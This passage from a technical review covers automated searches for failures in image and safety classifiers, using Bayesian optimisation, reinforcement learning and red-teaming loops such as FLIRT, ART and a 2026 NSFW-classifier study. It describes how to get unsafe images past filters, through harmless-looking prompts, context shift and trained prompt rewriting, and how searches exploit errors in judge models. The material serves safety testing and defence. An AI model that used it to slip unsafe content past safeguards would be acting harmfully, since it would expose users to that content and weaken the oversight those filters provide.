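Le Coz and colleagues write that their rule is "inspired by" expected improvement and picks the combination with the most potential to improve on the best so far, but they give no formula. They replaced the Gaussian process with Lasso because it predicted best from small amounts of data. Lasso is a form of linear regression that assigns a weight to each attribute value and sets unhelpful weights to zero. On its own, it predicts a single number, with no uncertainty estimate σ. Unless the team added one that the paper does not mention, their search always tested the combination with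 the highest predicted failure rate, and the only deliberate exploration was the ten random tests at the start.

### A choice between two candidates

To see what the uncertainty term adds, suppose the highest failure rate so far is 40%. The surrogate predicts 42% for candidate A, with a σ of 2 points, and 30% for candidate B, with a σ of 20 points.

| Candidate | μ | σ | z | First term (exploitation) | Second term (exploration) | Expected improvement |
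|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.42 | 0.02 | 1.0 | 0.017 | 0.005 | 0.022 |
| B | 0.30 | 0.20 | −0.5 | −0.031 | 0.070 | 0.040 |
| B, with half the uncertainty | 0.30 | 0.10 | −1.0 | −0.016 | 0.024 | 0.008 |

The rule picks B. B's failure rate has a 69% chance of being below 40%, but it could also be far above that, while A can beat the record by only a few points. If the search then tests a combination similar to B, and this halves B's uncertainty without changing its prediction, A becomes the better choice. A rule that used only the predictions would pick A in both cases.

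Expected improvement has two drawbacks for this task. First, it assumes exact measurements, but a failure rate from 50 images is noisy. If the true rate is 30%, the typical error is about 6.5 points. The highest of many noisy results is therefore probably an overestimate. *Thinking inside the box* (2022) notes that more sophisticated rules outperform expected improvement when measurements are noisy. Second, expected improvement is designed to find the single worst combination, while a tester wants all the bad ones. Once the search has found a combination that fails 60% of the time, another that is confidently predicted to fail 45% of the time scores close to zero, although it would also be a serious failure.

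### How quickly the search found the weak spots

The team tested one classifier, ViT-B/16, trained on the ImageNet photo collection. They turned it into a dog detector by adding up the probabilities it gave to ImageNet's 119 dog breeds. It was more than 99% accurate on ImageNet's validation photographs. On the generated images, it recognised 98% of white dogs seen from the side on a sunny beach, but only 66% of the blue dogs in the foggy mountains.

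They compared Bayesian optimisation with random selection, combinatorial testing and a genetic algorithm. The genetic algorithm keeps the combinations with the most failures, mixes their attributes and makes occasional random changes. They also included an "oracle" that had access to every result in advance, to show the best possible order. They had stored the results for the whole grid, so each run only had to look them up. They averaged ten runs per method.

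Bayesian optimisation did best, followed by the genetic algorithm. Combinatorial testing was little better than random selection. The paper gives two figures for how many tests Bayesian optimisation needed to find all 103 combinations in the worst tenth of the grid. One is about 300 tests, and the other is about 40% of the grid, which would be about 410 tests. Random selection would find only about 30 of the 103 in 300 tests. At 12 minutes per test, 300 tests take 60 hours.

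One comparison gave each method 61 tests, the number that combinatorial testing had selected. Le Coz and colleagues describe this as coverage with n = 3, but covering every combination of colour, location and weather on this grid would take almost 200 tests, so the 61 probably covered only pairs. Fuller coverage might not have helped much, since combinatorial testing is designed to spread tests out and the score rewarded concentrating them.

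The search was fast because a linear surrogate has to learn only 24 weights, one for each attribute value, instead of 1,032 separate failure rates. This works if each attribute adds the same difficulty regardless of the others. Metzen and colleagues found a failure that doesn't follow this pattern. A ViT-B/16 classifier mistook 300 of 1,000 images of minivans for snowplows when the minivan was small, orange, seen from behind and in front of a snowy forest. Changing any one of these attributes alone did not mislead it. A model with a separate weight for each attribute can only approximate such a failure by slightly raising its predictions for everything orange and everything snowy. Le Coz and colleagues acknowledge that their search may miss a combination that is hard for different reasons from the others.

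The generator also caused some apparent failures. Nearly all its images of a green dog on a rainy mountain night looked like cartoons, and changing the rain to snow removed the effect. Green and blue dogs are rare, so a weakness on them may matter little in practice.

### Mapping a failure landscape with reinforcement learning

In *Failures Are Fated, But Can Be Faded*, Sagar, Taparia and Senanayake (2024) instead used reinforcement learning to map a model's "failure landscape", meaning which changes to an input make the model fail and how consistently. In reinforcement learning, a program learns by trial and error which actions earn the most reward. Their program, a deep Q-network, estimates the reward of each possible action on the current image.

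For image classifiers, an action was one of 125 combinations of rotation, darkening and change in colour saturation. The program received a penalty if the classifier still gave the right answer, and a reward if it gave a wrong one, with a higher reward the more confident the classifier was.

The search has a coarse mode and a fine mode, which the paper calls macroscopic and microscopic. In the coarse mode, the program can jump to any of the 125 combinations, which shows roughly where the failures lie. An engineer then chooses an area to inspect. In the fine mode, the program starts from a known point and makes small changes. It loses reward for each step, so it learns to reach a failure in as few steps as possible. Le Coz and colleagues have no equivalent of the fine mode because most of their attributes, such as location, have no small steps between values.

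| Classifier | Failures found by random search | Best simple baseline | Deep Q-network |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet | 33 | 44 | 499 |
| ResNet50 | 22 | 22 | 153 |
| EfficientNetV2 Large | 13 | 22 | 109 |

These gaps probably overstate the benefit of learning. The simple baselines chose which ImageNet category to take images from, while the network learned which distortion to apply, so the methods differed in what they controlled as well as in how they searched. The network's failures were also less varied by the paper's entropy measure. Sagar and colleagues interpret this as greater certainty about the failures found, but it is a disadvantage for a tester who wants many separate failure regions.

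They also tried Bayesian optimisation with standard settings. They report that it tended to get stuck on a local optimum in their larger action spaces and that it handles discrete choices badly without modification. Le Coz and colleagues had good results on a discrete grid, but they used a linear surrogate and a different task, so the two sets of results do not show which method is better.

A follow-up by the same team, *LLM-Assisted Red Teaming of Diffusion Models* (2024), applied the approach to an image generator. OpenAI's GPT-4o wrote the base prompts and scored the images. Its prompts contained 1,310 different words, compared with 61 in the 21 prompts the team had written by hand. The team also added a screening step that drops any attribute value whose total contribution to the reward is below average. Screening reduces the number of tests, but, like a linear surrogate, it can discard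 a value that causes failures only in one combination.

### Related searches from 2025 and 2026

The largest search over attributes so far tests image generators instead of classifiers. In *FailureAtlas*, Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2025) combined 758 subjects with up to two of 437 attributes, which gave about 7.36 million possible descriptions. They generated 25 images for each description they tested and had a VLM check whether the images matched the prompt. After every 10,000 descriptions, they retrained a predictor and next tested the descriptions it rated most likely to fail, which roughly doubled the speed at which they found failures. They found more than 247,000 descriptions on which Stable Diffusion 1.5 failed.

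Most of the reduction in search effort came from a simpler rule. If the generator failed to draw a dog, the search skipped every more detailed description of a dog, such as a jumping dog or a brown dog. For Stable Diffusion 1.5, this cut the number of two-attribute descriptions to 4.2% of the original. The rule assumes that extra detail only makes a picture harder to draw. It would not suit a safety classifier, because adding a harmless detail can change the classifier's decision in either direction, as the 2022 audit of Stable Diffusion's filter found.

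Duan, Che and Yang (2026), in *Testing Neural Networks via Bayesian-Guided Exploration of Decision Landscapes*, kept the Gaussian process but changed the acquisition rule to μ + κσ, where the tester sets κ, the weight on uncertainty. In the example above, κ = 1 gives candidate A a score of 0.44 and B a score of 0.50, so the search tests B. With κ = 0.5, the scores are 0.43 and 0.40, so it tests A. The method finds the parts of a picture that most influence the classifier and alters the pixels there. It found more failures, and more varied ones, than the other methods in the comparison. But it needs access to the classifier's internals, and altered pixels don't give the tester a description of a failure region.

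*Discovering Failure Modes in Vision-Language Models using RL* (2026) also used reinforcement learning, training a program to write questions about images that a target VLM would answer wrongly, with another VLM checking the answers. The program found 126 failures, compared with 109 for the best baseline. These included failures in 11 types of skill that no other method had tested, some of which turned up only late in training, after the program had exploited the target's basic weaknesses.

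### What a safety classifier would change

*Query-Efficient Black-Box Red Teaming via Bayesian Optimization* (2023) had already used Bayesian optimisation for safety testing, including a search of Stable Diffusion 1.4 with a limit of 5,000 queries. It searched for prompts that lead a model to produce harmful output, not for errors in the classifier that checks the finished image. Applying the loop to that classifier would mean changing how the loop gets its labels and images.

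In the dog experiment, the prompt supplied the label. Metzen and colleagues state that this assumes every image clearly belongs to the category its prompt names. It is often less clear whether a picture is violent enough to break a policy, as the labellers of UnsafeBench found. Many generators have also been trained or filtered to avoid unsafe content, so a prompt for an unsafe picture may produce a tamer one.

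Suppose a tester generates 50 images from one description, and the generator tones down 20 of them enough to make them safe. The classifier blocks the 30 unsafe images and passes the 20 safe ones, so it makes no errors. If the tester labelled all 50 images unsafe because the prompt asked for unsafe content, they would record 20 misses, a rate of 40%. If a judge labelled each image but wrongly called four of the safe ones unsafe, the apparent miss rate would be 4 out of 34, or 12%. Either error would raise the surrogate's predicted miss rate for similar descriptions, and the search would use more of its evaluations on them.

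Metzen and colleagues checked for this kind of mistake in two ways. On one set of minivan images, one classifier labelled 25% as snowplows and another only 1%, which suggests that the images did show minivans. They also collected 16 real photographs that matched the description, and the classifiers misclassified between 6 and 8 of them as snowplows.

A generator may also refuse a prompt. The tester should record the refusal as missing data, since entering it as zero misses would lead the surrogate to predict that the description is safe. Metzen and colleagues point out that a search can't find weaknesses on subjects that the generator can't draw. Giakoumoglou and colleagues used open generators with their external filters switched off, which avoids some refusals but doesn't help with subjects that a generator never learned to draw.

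Filtering images with CLIP, as Le Coz and colleagues did, could also hide failures. If CLIP misreads an unsafe image, the filter may discard it for not matching its prompt. A classifier built on CLIP is likely to get such images wrong, so discarding them would make the measured miss rate too low.

The surrogate would also have to account for noise that differs between batches. Only the unsafe images in a batch count towards the miss rate, and their number varies. If the true miss rate is 30%, an estimate from 30 unsafe images has a typical error of about 8 percentage points, and an estimate from five has a typical error of about 20. Frazier notes that almost all work on Bayesian optimisation assumes the same amount of noise in every test. A tester can adjust the surrogate to give less weight to batches with few unsafe images, or keep generating until each batch has enough of them, which takes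 the most images for the descriptions that the generator most often tones down.

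## Search loops that use a safety classifier as the judge

The dog experiment needed no separate judge because the prompt supplied each label. A search for unsafe images does need one, and the easiest option is an existing safety classifier. Three systems from 2023 and 2024, FLIRT, ART and SAGE, search for bad outputs from an image generator and use classifiers to determine which outputs count as bad. They were designed to test generators, but their results also show what happens when a search relies on a judge that makes mistakes.

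### FLIRT and its rules for keeping examples

In the system that Mehrabi, Goyal and colleagues (2023), in *FLIRT*, describe, a small language model called GPT-Neo writes the test prompts. It works by in-context learning, which means that it imitates examples placed in its input and needs no retraining. Each iteration has four steps:

1. The language model reads an instruction and four example prompts, then writes a new prompt.
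2. The image generator makes a picture from it.
3. Two classifiers, Q16 and NudeNet, score the picture. A flag from either counts as a success.
4. After a success, a rule decides whether the new prompt replaces one of the examples.

The researchers wrote the first examples by hand and compared four replacement rules. The table gives the results on Stable Diffusion 1.4, averaged over three runs of 1,000 iterations.

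| Rule | Example that a successful prompt replaces | Images flagged (%) | Unique prompts (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| First in, first out | The oldest | 54.2 | 40.3 |
| Last in, first out | The newest | 63.1 | 94.2 |
| Scoring | The lowest-scoring, if the new prompt scores higher | 85.2 | 57.1 |
| Scoring with last in, first out | The newest, if the new prompt scores higher | 69.7 | 97.3 |
| Older method without a continuous loop | – | 33.6 | 97.8 |

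"First in, first out" soon discards the handwritten examples, and the search can drift from its original aim. "Last in, first out" keeps all but one of them. The scoring rule rates each prompt by the sum of the two classifiers' probabilities that its picture is unsafe. This rule has the highest success rate, but it tends to repeat a successful prompt once it finds one.

The success rate therefore overstates how well the scoring rule works. In 1,000 iterations, the search using that rule produced about 571 different prompts, so at most 571 different prompts succeeded. With the combined rule, it produced about 973 different prompts and failed 303 times, so at least 670 different prompts succeeded. Even these may be close variations on each other, since the measure excludes only exact repeats.

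A tester can also build variety into the score. Mehrabi and colleagues added a weighted term that rises as the examples become less similar in meaning. Raising the weight produced more varied prompts but fewer successes, a trade-off between exploration and exploitation.

They also ran the loop with Stable Diffusion's own filter switched on. This comes closer to testing a safety classifier, because a success now requires an image that gets past the filter but is flagged by Q16 or NudeNet. The scoring rule still succeeded 86.3% of the time, and the combined rule 48.7%. Some of these successes probably occurred because the filter doesn't check for violence, a gap identified in the 2022 audit.

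### ART and harmless-looking prompts

Many of FLIRT's prompts openly asked for harmful content. In one run of the scoring rule, a text classifier rated 82.7% of the prompts toxic, so a prompt filter might have stopped them. Penalising toxicity cut that share to 6.7% but also lowered the success rate from 93.2% to 53.6%.

*ART* (2024) mainly searches for harmless-looking prompts that produce unsafe pictures, since an ordinary user could write one innocently. It uses two fine-tuned models. The Writer, a language model based on Llama 2, drafts a prompt for a category such as violence. The Guide, a VLM based on LLaVA, examines the prompt and the resulting picture and suggests how to bring the picture closer to the category. The Writer then revises the prompt, and the cycle runs for 50 rounds.

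Judging comes after the last round. Four text classifiers first remove any prompt that looks unsafe. The generator then makes five pictures from each remaining prompt, and six image classifiers check them. The tests covered three versions of Stable Diffusion, with seven categories and 255 prompts per category:

| Generator | Prompts that led to a flagged image (%) |
|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 1.5 | 56.25 |
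| Stable Diffusion 2.1 | 57.87 |
| Stable Diffusion XL | 63.31 |

For comparison, the rate on Stable Diffusion 1.5 was 44.31% for a language model trained by reinforcement learning and 6.27% for ordinary photo captions.

The caption counts show that a prompt succeeded if any classifier flagged any of its five pictures, so each prompt had 30 chances to succeed. Only 24 of the 7,440 verdicts on the caption pictures were flags (0.3%), yet 16 of the 248 captions that passed the text check counted as successes (6.5%). *ART* attributes these successes mainly to the classifiers' sensitivity to negative content.

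Three of the six judges, all image classifiers, had also helped select the training data. The Writer and the Guide learned from prompts and pictures on the Lexica gallery, and the team kept a pair only if three text classifiers passed the prompt and at least one of these image classifiers flagged the picture. If Q16, one of the three, tends to flag harmless pictures of soldiers, the two models could learn to produce such pictures and have them counted as successes. The team added the other three judges to reduce this overfitting. But one flag is enough for a picture to count as unsafe, so the added judges can't cancel a false alarm from the original three.

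### Why the loop cannot find its judge's misses

When the aim is to test a generator, a wrong verdict distorts the success rate. The problem is worse for a tester who wants to find a safety classifier's errors and uses that same classifier as the judge:

1. The loop counts an image as a success only if the judge flags it.
2. The judge passes its own misses, so they never count as successes.
3. The loop therefore moves away from descriptions that produce many misses.
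4. The judge flags its own false alarms, so they earn as much as correct detections. If false alarms are easier to produce, the loop moves towards them.

The first two steps follow from the definitions. The third needs qualification because the loop may still generate misses by accident, and a person who checked all the saved images could find them. A loop that uses scores, as FLIRT's scoring rule does, may also give partial credit to an unsafe image just below the threshold. It then favours changes that raise the score, which turn the miss into a correct detection.

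The effect is easy to calculate. Suppose that a share u of the images from one description are unsafe, and that the judge misses a share m of the unsafe images and flags a share f of the safe ones. The loop's success rate is then

u(1 − m) + (1 − u)f

Here are three invented descriptions, with 100 images from each:

| Description | Unsafe images | Images flagged | Misses | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
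| A | 100 | 50 | 50 | 0 |
| B | 100 | 5 | 95 | 0 |
| C | 0 | 60 | 0 | 60 |

The loop ranks C first, which contains nothing unsafe, and ranks B last, although B is the worst failure region for misses. A tester looking for false alarms can use this behaviour. If every image is known to be safe, u is 0, the success rate equals f, and the loop searches only for false alarms.

If the judge is a different classifier from the filter, as in FLIRT's test with the filter on, the loop can find unsafe images that the filter passes and the judge flags. It can't find unsafe images that both miss, and it records the judge's false alarms as misses by the filter.

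### Evidence that searches exploit judge errors

Mehrabi and colleagues tested whether judge errors mattered by randomly flipping 5%, 10% or 20% of the classifiers' verdicts, and the scoring rule still outperformed the others. But random errors are equally likely on every kind of image, so a search can't learn where to find them, whereas real classifiers repeatedly make the same mistakes on particular kinds of image.

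SAGE, a search method introduced in *Discovering Failure Modes of Text-guided Diffusion Models via Adversarial Search* (Liu, Kortylewski and colleagues, 2023; published at ICLR 2024), gives direct evidence of the problem. It looks for images that leave out the object named in the prompt, such as a cat, by changing either the rest of the prompt or the generator's random starting noise until image classifiers no longer detect the object. The team found that most of the images with a high loss, where the classifiers were surest that the object was missing, did show the object, which the classifiers had failed to recognise.

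In a standard attack on the starting noise of Stable Diffusion 2.1, 64.3% of the searches succeeded according to the classifiers, but only 12.5% did according to human evaluators.

The remedy was a set of classifiers that a search would find harder to fool together. SAGE adds up their verdicts as

D = Σ (1 − 2Pᵢ)

where Pᵢ is the probability that classifier i gives to the object being present. Suppose there are four classifiers and each gives a probability of 0.95, so D is −3.6. Fooling one of them completely raises D only to −1.7. If the object really is missing and all four give 0.05, D is +3.6.

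The first set of classifiers still failed on drastic changes of style and on adversarial noise, so the team trained another on images reduced to their outlines, which forced it to rely on shape instead of texture. In a comparison of 40 runs, adding this classifier raised the share of true failures from 32.5% to 77.5%. In the main experiment on starting noise, the classifiers labeled every search a success, but people confirmed only 80.7%, so the classifiers were wrong about a fifth of the reported failures.

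SAGE probably overstates the danger for systems like FLIRT, because it follows its classifiers' gradients, which show directly how to change their verdicts. A loop that rewrites prompts has only the verdicts or scores. In SAGE's own search over prompts, the classifiers made the opposite error and missed failures. People judged 67.5% of the resulting Stable Diffusion images to be failures, but the classifiers counted only 45.4%. The classifiers checked only for the named object, so the search could not reward images that failed to match the prompt in other ways, which people also counted as failures.

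*A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) found a similar problem with safety judges for language models. People labelled 6,642 outputs that an automatic judge had flagged as harmful, and rated only 1,437 of them harmful. One search method makes up to 10,000 attempts at each request and keeps the output that a judge rates most harmful. This method benefited disproportionately from false alarms, because with enough attempts, the judge will eventually flag a harmless output.

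### Using several judges

An obvious response is to ask more than one classifier, but the effect depends on how the tester combines the verdicts. Suppose three judges each miss 30% of unsafe images and flag 10% of safe ones, and their errors are independent:

| Rule for flagging an image | Unsafe images missed | Safe images flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Any one judge | 2.7% | 27.1% |
| At least two | 21.6% | 2.8% |
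| All three | 65.7% | 0.1% |

ART uses the first rule, which catches more unsafe images but also produces many false alarms that the search can exploit. Wang and colleagues labeled the images for SafeAtlas-VL with GPT-5.4 and GPT-4o separately and kept only those on which the two models agreed. This gives cleaner labels but discards disputed images, which are likely to include many that a safety classifier gets wrong.

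In practice, judges' errors are not independent. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) measured this for nine language models on a text task. If k judges have an average correlation of φ between their errors, they are equivalent to about k/(1 + (k − 1)φ) independent judges. The nine models had φ = 0.391, so they were equivalent to about 2.18 independent judges. All nine were wrong on 5.1% of the items, while independent errors would have produced fewer than one such item in the whole test.

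A search is likely to end up on these shared errors. *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking* (2026) explains that averaging suppresses the errors peculiar to one judge but leaves those they all make. The tester will also get no warning, because consistent shared errors produce no disagreement to detect, as *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models* (2026) points out. SAGE's outline classifier helped because it relied on different information from the others. By the same reasoning, pairing Q16 with Stable Diffusion's filter offers limited protection, since both are built on CLIP.

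### Using a stronger judge

A better classifier should make fewer errors of either kind. In the March 2026 comparison from *When Understanding Becomes a Risk*, Stable Diffusion's filter matched human labels on 59.0% of 400 images, Unsafe Diffusion on 73.5% and OpenAI's moderation service on 89.2%. Using the best classifier instead of the worst would cut wrong verdicts from 164 to about 43. The two people who labelled the images had an agreement score of 0.786, where 1 is perfect, before they settled their differences by discussion.

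The comparison doesn't divide these errors into misses and false alarms, so it can't show which kind a search would produce more of. The figures also describe a random sample, while a search produces more of whatever earns a reward. If the 43 errors include a few false alarms of one kind, a loop could produce hundreds more. The 89.2% figure is also not typical of automatic labels, which matched the majority of human annotators on 81% of 1,000 generated images in *ShieldCLIP* (2026).

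Changing the judge can also change which generator looks safest. On one set of long, detailed prompts, OpenAI's service flagged a larger share of images from each of five multimodal models than from either of two Stable Diffusion models. With Unsafe Diffusion as the judge, Janus, one of the five, had a lower rate than both Stable Diffusion models (31.3%, against 38.3% and 33.7%), though the multimodal models still produced more unsafe images overall.

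The choice of judge matters even between classifiers that cover much the same content. *From Seed to Harvest* (Quaye, Rastogi and colleagues, 2025) compared several ways of producing test prompts and scored the images with NudeNet and Stable Diffusion's filter, which mainly detect sexual content. For prompts that language models wrote from a list of strategies, without human examples, NudeNet flagged 51.4% of the images and the filter flagged 1.5%. That method ranked first of four under NudeNet and last under the filter.

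Newer judges have not removed the problem. Ma, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Automatic Red Teaming for Implicit Vulnerabilities of Text-to-Image Models*, ran ART and an adapted version of FLIRT on recent generators, along with their own system, AdvPIE. AdvPIE combines the aims of the two older systems by scoring the prompt and the image separately in every round and rewarding a harmful image from a harmless-looking prompt. The success rates on Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large, in percent, were:

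| Search | Gemma 3 as judge | LlavaGuard | Google SafeSearch |
|---|---|---|---|
| ART | 45.08 | 34.42 | 1.58 |
| FLIRT, adapted | 50.06 | 43.36 | 1.31 |
| AdvPIE | 57.83 | 45.41 | 1.70 |

SafeSearch's policy covers a narrower range of content, which explains part of the difference. AdvPIE comes first in every column, but its lead over FLIRT falls from 7.8 points under Gemma 3 to 2.1 under LlavaGuard. The smaller lead may be the fairer measure, because Gemma 3 also guides AdvPIE's search. On another generator, FLUX, however, the two leads were almost equal.

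### Having people check

People can do all the judging instead. Quaye, Parrish and colleagues (2024) ran *Adversarial Nibbler*, a public competition in which participants wrote a harmless-looking prompt, saw up to 12 images and picked out a harmful one. No classifier had to flag the image, so participants could submit images that every classifier would miss. Five trained raters then checked each submission; their average accuracy was 92% on test images with known answers.

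Having people write prompts and label the results is slow. In just over three months, 88 people submitted prompts, and the first round yielded about 1,500 examples with detailed human labels. The work also exposes people to disturbing images, which is one reason Mehrabi and colleagues preferred classifiers.

Checking a sample takes less work. Ma and colleagues had three annotators examine 220 prompts and images for each combination of method and generator. On FLUX, AdvPIE's success rate was 58.7% according to Gemma 3 but 11.0% according to a majority of the annotators. The annotators' test was stricter because they also had to judge the prompt harmless and saw only one image, while the automatic count needed just one flagged image out of three. The annotators also disagreed with each other, and the success rate was 37.0% if one vote was enough but 2.0% if all three had to agree.

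*FVH-Bench* (2026), a safety benchmark for image generators, combines both approaches. Three models score each image, and the benchmark compares the average of their scores with human ratings of the same image. Comparing only each generator's average score would let errors in opposite directions cancel out. A tester can also ask a model judge narrower factual questions about what a picture shows, as *SafetyPairs* did to check its edits.

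People can find a judge's errors only in the images they check. The annotators for *A Coin Flip for Safety* saw only outputs that a judge had flagged, because checking the rest would have spent the budget on mostly harmless images. Their labels can be used to correct an inflated success rate, by multiplying it by the share of flagged outputs that are actually harmful, but not to find harmful outputs that the judge missed.

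Suppose a loop makes 1,000 images and the judge flags 600. People check 100 of the flagged images and find 45 unsafe, which suggests that about 270 of the 600 are unsafe. This lowers the estimated success rate from 60% to 27%. They then check 100 of the 400 unflagged images and find 10 unsafe, which suggests that the judge missed about 40 of 310 unsafe images, or 13%. Checking only the flagged images would not have revealed these misses.

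## Exploration and exploitation in the 2026 study of NSFW image classifiers

In *Red-Teaming NSFW Image Classifiers as Text-to-Image Safeguards*, Xie, Xie and colleagues (2026) used image generators to find faults in safety classifiers, whereas FLIRT and ART had used safety classifiers to find faults in image generators. In the exploration stage, they generated a large and varied set of unsafe images and recorded which ones each classifier missed. In the exploitation stage, they used those misses to train a language model to rewrite new prompts so that classifiers are more likely to miss the resulting images.

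### Context shift

The study focuses on context shift, the effect the 2022 audit found when unrelated detail let explicit pictures through Stable Diffusion's filter. Xie and colleagues report that most classifiers easily block an unsafe subject in an empty scene but may pass the same subject in a fuller one.

Let m(u, c) be the probability that a classifier misses an image with unsafe content u in context c. The effect of moving from a plain context c₀ to another context c is

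m(u, c) − m(u, c₀)

This difference would be zero for every context if the classifier responded only to the unsafe content. The comparison is fair only if the correct label stays the same across contexts. A policy might permit a picture of an open wound in a surgical textbook but forbid it elsewhere, in which case the classifier's output should depend on the context.

Context shift can expose what a classifier has learned because training reinforces any feature that separates the unsafe training images from the safe ones. Suppose most violent images in a training set are dark and most safe ones are bright. Darkness then helps the classifier score well, both in training and on test images from the same source. If a violent scene is set in bright sunshine, a classifier that has learned to recognise violence will still block it, but one that relies on darkness may pass it. A classifier that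 relies on darkness may also block an image of a harmless street at night.

Context can also matter because harmless detail can outweigh a small unsafe area when a classifier summarises the whole picture. *USD* (2025) similarly notes that earlier detectors mostly worked from overall image features, while the harm often lies in particular entities. It proposes a detector based on scene graphs, which record the objects in a picture and how they relate to each other.

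### An earlier case in DALL-E 3's classifier

OpenAI's *DALL·E 3 System Card* (2023) describes an image classifier that detects "racy" images, meaning those with nudity or sexual content. It consists of a CLIP feature extractor with a small scoring model on top. While building the classifier, OpenAI found that it missed some unsafe images because only a small part of the picture was offensive.

The team started from 100,000 safe images and 100,000 racy ones. They replaced a region covering 20% of each safe image with a racy image and labelled the result unsafe. Training on these alone could have taught the classifier to look for pasted patches, whatever they contained. The team therefore made a second version of each safe image, with another safe image pasted in the same place, and labelled it safe.

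The card gives results on a standard test and on a hard set of 64 unsafe images, many of which have small offensive areas. Each row adds one change to the row above:

| Version | Standard test: unsafe images caught (%) | Standard test: false alarms (%) | Hard set: images caught, of 64 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 88.9 | 22.3 | 1 |
| Better training settings | 87.6 | 16.9 | 7 |
| Cleaner labels | 87.4 | 9.6 | 24 |
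| More data with clean labels | 88.2 | 10.6 | 31 |
| Images with pasted patches | 88.1 | 10.4 | 41 |
| Three crops of each picture, keeping the highest score | 88.1 | 10.4 | 50 |

Between the first and last versions of the classifier, recall on the standard test hardly changed, while the number of hard images caught rose from 1 to 50. Standard recall alone would not have shown this improvement.

Checking each picture in three crops helped the baseline classifier recognise one more hard image and the improved final version nine more. The baseline apparently had trouble recognising the content even when it took up more of the view. Because the hard set is small and mixes several kinds of image, we can't tell how much of the improvement came from small areas.

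Correcting the training labels brought the largest single gain, 17 images. OpenAI had first labelled its training images by running a text classifier on the prompts, then found that prompts flagged as unsafe could still produce safe images. It corrected the labels with a Microsoft image classifier, after checking 1,024 images by hand to set the threshold.

### Exploration with 36,000 images

Xie and colleagues generated 36,000 NSFW images for the exploration stage, about nine times as many as the 4,048 unsafe images in UnsafeBench, by Qu and colleagues. The larger set has enough images to estimate rough miss rates for rare contexts. A context that accounts for one unsafe image in a thousand would supply about 36 images in this set, compared with about four in UnsafeBench.

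Each classifier passed between 4.1% and 36% of the nude and sexual images as safe. The classifiers included GPT-4o and Gemini, general-purpose VLMs that developers can instruct to act as safety classifiers. The 36% rate is not unusually high. In the October 2026 test of three moderation services, Amazon's Rekognition missed about 29% of sexual images and OpenAI's service missed about 70%, though that test used different images and counted even mild content as unsafe.

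If both ends of the range refer to the same images, the best classifier missed at most 4.1 of every 100 and the worst missed 36, so the best must have caught at least 31.9 of those 36, or about 89%. Most of those images could therefore be classified correctly, and the worst classifier missed them because of its own limitations.

A set of unsafe images can measure only misses, so a classifier may have a low miss rate because it blocks too much, as GPT-4o mini did on Google's violence test. Testing whether the classifier with the 4.1% miss rate recognises unsafe content or is merely strict would also require harmless images in the same contexts, like the second version of each patched image in OpenAI's training set.

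Labelling errors distort low miss rates proportionally more than high ones. Suppose 3% of the images labelled unsafe are actually safe, and every classifier correctly passes them. A classifier with an apparent miss rate of 4.1% would then miss only about 1.1% of unsafe images, while one with an apparent rate of 36% would miss about 34%. The worst classifier's miss rate would be about 30 times the best's, instead of nine times. Checking a random 1,000 images by hand would estimate a 3% labelling error to within about one percentage point, which is accurate enough to correct the higher miss rate but would leave the lower one very uncertain.

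An overall miss rate also doesn't show how much context matters. Suppose two classifiers each miss 10% of the images in a set that covers ten contexts equally. One misses 10% in every context, while the other misses 2% in nine contexts and 82% in the tenth. Only the second has a failure region, and its operator could fix much of the problem by adding training images from that one context. The first needs general improvement. To tell them apart, a tester has to calculate the miss rate for each context and compare contexts that contain the same unsafe content.

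### Exploitation with a trained prompt writer

The order of the two stages resembles the Explore-then-Commit plan. But Xie and colleagues trained a language model on the failures from many contexts and had it rewrite prompts it had not seen, instead of spending the rest of the budget on one group of images. ART also trained a model to write prompts, but its training examples were images that classifiers had flagged, whereas Xie and colleagues used cases that classifiers had missed.

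Testing on unseen prompts matters because a model could memorise the prompts that worked. If its rewrites of new prompts also lead to more misses, the failures must have something in common that the model can learn from text, which chance failures would not. This is stronger evidence of a systematic weakness than a collection of missed images, although the test is easier when the new prompts closely resemble the training prompts than when they describe a different kind of content.

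A model trained to rewrite prompts exploits a failure region without describing it. Its knowledge of the region is spread across its weights, so an engineer who wants to fix the classifier still has to compare the original and rewritten prompts, group the changes and measure the miss rate for each group.

Xie and colleagues report that rewriting made images up to six times as likely to evade detection. For a classifier that initially misses 4.1% of images, a sixfold increase would raise the miss rate to about 25%. A classifier that starts at 36% can't reach a sixfold increase, since it would miss every image once its rate had risen to about 2.8 times the starting value.

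| Miss rate before rewriting | Six times the miss rate | Six times the odds |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 6% | 5.7% |
| 4.1% | 24.6% | 20.4% |
| 10% | 60% | 40% |
| 36% | impossible | 77.1% |

The classifier with the sixfold increase must have originally missed no more than one in six unsafe images. A large multiple can therefore mean that the classifier did well on the original prompts. Suppose rewriting raises one classifier's miss rate from 1% to 6% and another's from 36% to 72%. The first has the larger multiple, but the second passes twelve times as many unsafe images after rewriting.

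The last column of the table shows one way to avoid the problem, which is to compare odds. The odds of a miss are the number of misses divided by the number of detections, so a miss rate of 10% means odds of 1 to 9. Multiplying those odds by six gives 6 to 9, or a miss rate of 40%. Odds can grow without limit, so the same multiple is possible from any starting rate between 0 and 100%. Reporting both miss rates is even simpler and lets readers calculate whichever comparison they need.

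Multiples are also unreliable when the starting count is small. If a classifier misses 2 of 100 images before rewriting and 12 of 100 afterwards, the estimated multiple is six, but the 95% confidence interval runs from about 1.4 to 26. If it misses 20 of 1,000 before and 120 of 1,000 afterwards, the interval narrows to between 3.8 and 9.6. A multiple reported as "up to" some value is even less reliable, because the largest of several noisy estimates is usually too high.

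### Three answers from the same images

Rewriting a prompt can make the unsafe content tamer as well as changing its context, and the size of the increase then depends on what the tester counts. Here is an invented case, in which the classifier never blocks a safe image:

| | Original prompts | Rewritten prompts | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Images generated | 1,000 | 1,000 | – |
| Unsafe images | 900 | 500 | – |
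| Unsafe images that pass | 45 | 150 | 3.3 times |
| Miss rate (share of unsafe images that pass) | 5% | 30% | 6 times |
| All images that pass | 145 | 650 | 4.5 times |

The classifier's miss rate rises sixfold, while the number of unsafe images that pass it and reach users rises by a factor of 3.3. The last row shows the result a tester would get by taking the labels from the prompts.

Even the miss rate can be misleading if the rewritten prompts produce milder images that still break the policy. These images lie closer to the boundary, where classifiers make more errors in any context. To separate the effect of context from that of mildness, the tester would have to compare images whose unsafe content is equally severe.

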